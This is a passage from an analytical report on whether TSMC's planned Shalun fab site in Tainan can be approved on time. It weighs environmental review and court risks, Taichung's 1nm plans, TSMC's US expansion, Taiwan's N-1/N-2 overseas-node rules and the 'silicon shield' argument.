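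Tainan's city government could try something similar at Shalun, but it would save little time now. If it started in December 2026 and worked as fast as Kaohsiung did, TSMC would have a permit in October 2027, a few months before the national reviews are due to finish. Kaohsiung saved so much time because it began almost two years before the Cabinet approved the national plan.

Shalun is also less suitable for a shortcut than Nanzih, because it is farmland with an endangered species on it, whereas Nanzih was an industrial site inside a city. The whole park is already in a second-stage review, and Taiwanese law forbids agencies to issue a development permit until a project's review is complete. To take the shortcut, the city would have to remove a block from the project and review it separately. Campaigners would very likely argue, with good reason, that this was a way of avoiding the fuller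 review.

Kaohsiung's approach caused problems too. At the 2021 meeting, according to the minutes, a city councillor complained that the authorities were squeezing an 18-year clean-up of the refinery into two years. Less than a year after TSMC got its permit, it changed the process it planned to use, and with it the chemicals. The city then had to commission a new environmental analysis and a health-risk assessment, according to the minutes of an August 2023 meeting. TSMC has not announced which node it would make at Shalun, so a review based on one process might also need a supplement if the company later chose another.

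Tainan showed at Anding that it can provide land quickly when the preparation is done. When TSMC's construction team visited the mayor at the end of 2025, the city promised the land within three months, Chang Ting-yuan (張婷媛), head of its economic development bureau, told Newtalk. The city had already planned the zone and taken it through the Interior Ministry. Chang also described the Anding plant as a 2nm fab, which supports Evertiq's account. Shalun still lacks the zoning, so the city cannot move as quickly there yet. If Shalun is late, other prepared land in Tainan may be more useful to TSMC than a small block inside the park.

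### The risk of a court case

Even if the project passes its environmental review, residents could still challenge the approval in court. Residents near the Qixing campus of the Central Taiwan Science Park, in Taichung, sued to cancel the approval of its environmental review and won in the first court. On 11 June 2026 a higher court threw out that judgment and sent the case back for retrial. It found that the lower court had failed to apply the law and had not given adequate reasons, the Central News Agency reported. The approval dated from before August 2023, when the agency that gave it became the Ministry of Environment, so it was at least nearly three years old and the courts had still not decided whether it was valid.

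Besides the Qixing case, another suit over an environmental review, in which the Central Taiwan Science Park Bureau took part, began in 2019. The government won about six years later, in March 2025, when Taiwan's Supreme Administrative Court dismissed the residents' appeal (最高行政法院 *112年度上字第650號*).

A suit over Shalun is quite likely if the bureau does not do more to protect the owls. The campaigners are well organised, they have film of the birds on the site, and the grass owl has the highest level of legal protection in Taiwan. Construction can continue during a suit unless a court orders a halt, so a case like Qixing's might leave the timetable unchanged. TSMC would then be spending hundreds of billions of Taiwan dollars on fabs while a court was still deciding whether the park's approval was lawful.

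## Whether the site would keep the most advanced chipmaking in Taiwan

Keeping the most advanced chipmaking in Taiwan can mean that TSMC develops its new nodes there, that each node enters volume production there first, or that most of the capacity for the newest nodes stays there. TSMC could do the first two and still build most of its new fabs in the United States.

The government has been firmest about keeping research in Taiwan. On 29 September 2026, amid rumours of more American fabs, Wu Cheng-wen said that TSMC's research and development would stay rooted in Taiwan and that this policy would never change, 三立新聞網 reported. In October the economics ministry said much the same about "key and forward-looking" technology, according to 三立新聞網. Wu's promise covers only research and development, so it would still hold if TSMC built every future fab abroad. It also has little to do with Shalun,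 where the reported plan is for six production fabs. TSMC already has a global research centre in Taiwan, and an industry figure in 三立新聞網's *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫* expected it to keep developing 1.4nm and other advanced nodes there.

Research helps keep early production nearby, because the engineers who develop a process usually have to work with the first fab for months to reduce the number of defective chips. This is a good reason to start a node in Taiwan, though not at Shalun in particular. Shalun is less than two hours by high-speed train from TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu, but Taichung is closer.

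### Why a large new site would help

TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.P. Chyn, said in Kaohsiung on 31 March 2025 that the company would "continue to look for space to expand investments in Taiwan," according to Reuters' *TSMC affirms commitment to Taiwan with new domestic fab amid overseas expansion*. 魏, of the financial news site 鉅亨網, reported that Chyn also said TSMC was still talking with the authorities about land suitable for fabs. TSMC had announced a US$100 billion investment in the United States earlier that month, and Premier Cho Jung-tai said at the event that the "most important foundations" would remain in Taiwan.

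The south has particular attractions for TSMC. When TSMC (2017) chose Tainan for its 3nm fab, it cited its existing cluster there and the nearby supply chain, and thanked the government for its commitments on land, water, electricity and environmental protection. The cluster has since grown, and Chyn said that the five Kaohsiung fabs, together with TSMC's fabs in Tainan, would form the largest chipmaking centre in the world. Shalun lies between the Kaohsiung and Tainan fabs, so suppliers could serve it from their existing depots, and many experienced engineers could transfer there without moving house.

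Building in Taiwan is also much cheaper. Chyn put the investment in Kaohsiung at more than NT$1.5 trillion, or about NT$300 billion for each fab. A fab that TSMC is considering in Texas would cost about NT$710 billion, according to 謝 (2026), in *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠*. The comparison is rough, because the Texas estimate is more recent and covers the first fab on an empty site, perhaps for a newer node. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that TSMC would rather expand in Taiwan when customers and politics allow.

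If TSMC keeps growing and runs out of large sites in Taiwan, it will build a rising share of its new fabs abroad, even if nobody decides to move production out of the country. Six fabs at Shalun would be one more than at the Kaohsiung site, enough to slow that shift noticeably.

### Taichung could make the first 1nm chips

TSMC does not have to build at Shalun, and it already has another site for its next generation of chips. By November 2025 it had begun foundation work in Taichung, where it could build up to four A14 fabs. SemiMedia's *TSMC starts foundation work for 1.4nm fab in Taichung* (2025) forecast trial production at the first fab by the end of 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. Earlier plans were for 2nm production on the same land, so the node can change even after TSMC has chosen a site.

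SemiMedia linked the change to American customers, who wanted newer nodes soon. It added that land for TSMC's next southern site was taking longer to develop than expected, so even more advanced nodes might start in Taichung. It did not name the southern site, but Shalun is the obvious candidate. SemiMedia is a small trade publication and gave no source for the delay or its possible effect. However, the Economic Daily News story of May 2026, about 1nm production coming early to Taichung, is consistent with its account.

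If Shalun runs late, 1nm production could start in Taichung instead. Tainan would lose jobs, but Taiwan would still have the first 1nm fab. Production could easily start in Taichung even without a delay, because Shalun is unlikely to produce chips before 2030, and by then Taichung should have a workforce with more than a year's experience of A14.

But Taichung has room for only four of these fabs. If A14, A13 and A12 sell well, TSMC will want to keep most of that space for them. It could start 1nm production in one Taichung fab and then need a site for the next three or four. Shalun would matter most at that point, probably in the early 2030s. It would have more effect on how much 1nm capacity Taiwan has than on whether Taiwan gets the node first.

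### TSMC's expansion in the United States

TSMC's American plans are far larger than what it has built there so far.

| Project | Node | Position in early December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | N4 | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Built | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16 | Not yet in production | No date given |
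| Arizona, at least four more | 2nm | Announced in July 2026 | No date given |
| Texas, one fab | 2nm or newer | Under consideration | 2031 |

*22,6 milliárd dolláros gyárat tervez a TSMC Texasban* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, gives the nodes for the first three fabs. *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜* (黃, 2026) reports that C.C. Wei gave the date for the second in October. By the time the second fab opens, TSMC will have been making the newer N2 in Taiwan for well over a year.

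TSMC first promised to invest US$12 billion in the United States. Its March 2025 plan raised the total to US$165 billion, and in July 2026 Wei added US$100 billion for Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* reports that the latest increase covers at least four more 2nm fabs.

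Taiwan's government has approved about a sixth of the US$265 billion that TSMC has now announced. On 2 July 2026 it let TSMC put US$20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary, the sixth such approval, which brought the total to US$44 billion, according to 中央社's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). Part of the gap exists because TSMC applies in instalments. But on 22 July the opposition lawmaker Lu Yu-ling (呂玉玲) asked the economics minister whether the company had submitted the newest US$100 billion for review at all, 三立新聞網 reported.

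In April 2025 Wei told investors that about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2nm and newer nodes would be in Arizona once the US$165 billion plan was complete, which would leave most of it in Taiwan. But for each extra fab in the United States, TSMC would have to add a little over two of the same size in Taiwan to keep the share at 30%. It would therefore need at least nine more in Taiwan to offset the four or more US fabs announced in July. Six fabs at Shalun would provide about two-thirds of those, so the site could substantially affect where most of the capacity ends up.

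The American total may grow again. In September 2026 there were rumours of six more advanced fabs, and 自由時報's *台積電德州新廠傳砸3.8兆* (2026) relayed American reports that they might be built in the Dallas area. Wei confirmed in October that he had sent a team to Texas. He said American customers kept asking for more capacity and that the US government was helping, but that TSMC had made no decision.

On 23 November TSMC's Arizona subsidiary applied for tax relief on one US$22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Texas. Construction would start in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031, according to *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵* (黃, 2026). The site covers about 1,300 hectares, more than twice the size of the whole Shalun park, so six fabs would easily fit. The Texas comptroller has backed the application, and the local school district will hold a public hearing on 10 December, according to KXXV's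 *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026). The district and the governor must still approve the tax relief. President Trump has said that TSMC will build in Texas, but the company says its plans are not final.

In the application, TSMC compares Texas with buying more land in Arizona and argues that Texas would be at a clear disadvantage without the tax relief. So if Texas loses this fab, the fab will probably go to Arizona, and land in Tainan would make little difference. Opening Shalun on time would not reduce American customers' demand for chips made closer to home or the threat of tariffs on imported chips, which Trump said in November might reach 200% in two years, according to 三立新聞網's *預告晶片關稅200%！ 川普驚爆：台積電將赴德州建廠*.

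This weakens the argument that fabs go abroad because Taiwan lacks land. A shortage of sites would limit how fast TSMC can grow in Taiwan, but much of its growth in the United States would happen anyway. Projects in the two countries compete for money and experienced engineers, and TSMC's capital spending for 2026 will be at most US$64 billion. If the company has to build quickly in Arizona and Texas, it may fill Shalun slowly even after the land is ready.

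### The rule on overseas nodes

Taiwanese officials have said that TSMC's overseas fabs must stay at least one generation behind its fabs in Taiwan. They call this rule "N-1", where N is the newest generation in production in Taiwan. On 12 March 2025 Liu Chin-ching, then the NDC's minister, told lawmakers that the rule would apply to TSMC's latest American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025).

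Parliament then amended the law on overseas investment. heise's *Now official* said in its headline that TSMC was "not allowed" to make cutting-edge chips in the United States, but the article noted that the amendment was general and that N-1 was the premier's account of what the government wanted.

Article 22 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025) requires companies to get approval before they invest in certain countries, industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry can refuse or set conditions if an investment would affect national security or harm the economy. After the investment, it can order changes and, in serious cases, a withdrawal. The law names no nodes or generations, but the ministry is to define by regulation which countries, technologies and amounts count, so it could in principle add a rule about nodes.

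Article 22 may not yet be in force. The amendment became law on 7 May 2025 but left the Cabinet to decide when the article takes effect. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* expected it to take effect by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether it has.

In December 2025 the government was considering a stricter version, N-2, which would keep overseas fabs two generations behind. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* and Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* (2025) both described it as a proposal. Particle.news' *Taiwan Reaffirms N-2 Export Limits, Keeping TSMC’s Cutting Edge at Home*, an automated news summary, presented it as an existing policy that Wu's deputy, Lin Fa-cheng, had restated, but it is safer to treat N-2 as a proposal.

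The effect on 1nm depends on what counts as a generation. The table groups A16 with N2, and A13 and A12 with A14.

| Newest node made in Taiwan | Newest allowed abroad under N-1 | Newest allowed abroad under N-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A14 | N2 and A16 | N3 |
| A10 | A14, A13 and A12 | N2 and A16 |

Under either rule, TSMC could not make A10 abroad until it had something newer in production in Taiwan. N-2 would also keep it from making 2nm chips in Arizona until A10 production began at home, in 2030 at the earliest, which would be hard to reconcile with its plan for the third Arizona fab. If officials counted every node on the roadmap as a generation, though, N-2 would let TSMC make A13 abroad as soon as A10 was in production in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware pointed out a similar problem with N2P, an improved version of N2, and A16, because TSMC planned to offer both as flagship nodes at the same time.

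A strict rule would make new fabs in Taiwan more valuable to TSMC, because the company could not upgrade its American fabs until it had moved to a newer process in Taiwan. If Taichung were full and Shalun were late, TSMC would have to delay its plans abroad or ask the government for an exception.

TSMC would probably get approval. The trade paper DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that officials nearly always approve the company's American investments because they believe it will not leak technology. The government would also find it hard to hold back fabs that Washington wants. For now, the rule is best seen as a policy that officials can apply or relax case by case. It also limits only which nodes TSMC can make abroad, so the company could comply fully and still have most of its capacity for slightly older nodes in the United States.

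### Whether the fabs protect Taiwan

Taiwanese often call TSMC the "sacred mountain protecting the country", and some mean this in a military as well as an economic sense. In 2021 Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called the chip industry a "silicon shield" in an article for Foreign Affairs. Supporters of the idea think China would hesitate to attack factories whose chips its economy needs. They also expect the United States and other countries to help Taiwan because those countries would lose so much if the factories stopped.

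Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, drew the opposite conclusion in September 2025. He asked how the United States would get the chips it needs to defend Taiwan if Taiwan makes 95% of the advanced ones, and he wanted American fabs to meet about half of US demand. Reuters noted that more production in the United States would also solve a major supply risk for Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, which are big TSMC customers.

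Lutnick's objection is strongest in a blockade, which could stop fuel from coming in and chips from going out without damaging any fabs. Taiwan imports nearly all its natural gas, and Shalun would probably rely heavily on gas-fired power. The shield might still work if other countries broke the blockade to get chips, but they would have to act before their chip stocks ran out.

Nobody can measure how much TSMC's fabs deter China, which has many other reasons not to start a war, but Shalun would probably add little. Most of the chips that other countries would miss come from TSMC's existing fabs, because cars, fighter jets and even many AI products use older nodes. If those fabs are not reason enough for the United States to defend Taiwan, six more are unlikely to be. Under an N-1 or N-2 rule, TSMC would make 1nm chips only in Taiwan for a few years, but it could make them in Taichung instead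 of Shalun.

Each new fab adds more directly to the natural risks. TSMC estimated its losses from a January 2025 earthquake centred in neighbouring Chiayi County at about NT$5.3 billion. The southern cluster is efficient because its fabs are close together, but Shalun would put more of TSMC's production in the same earthquake zone, and a drought like that of 2020 could affect the new and old fabs together. Shalun would therefore probably add more to the risks of concentration than to deterrence. Dividing 1nm production between Shalun and Taichung would reduce the risk from earthquakes and drought, but a blockade would cut off both sites.
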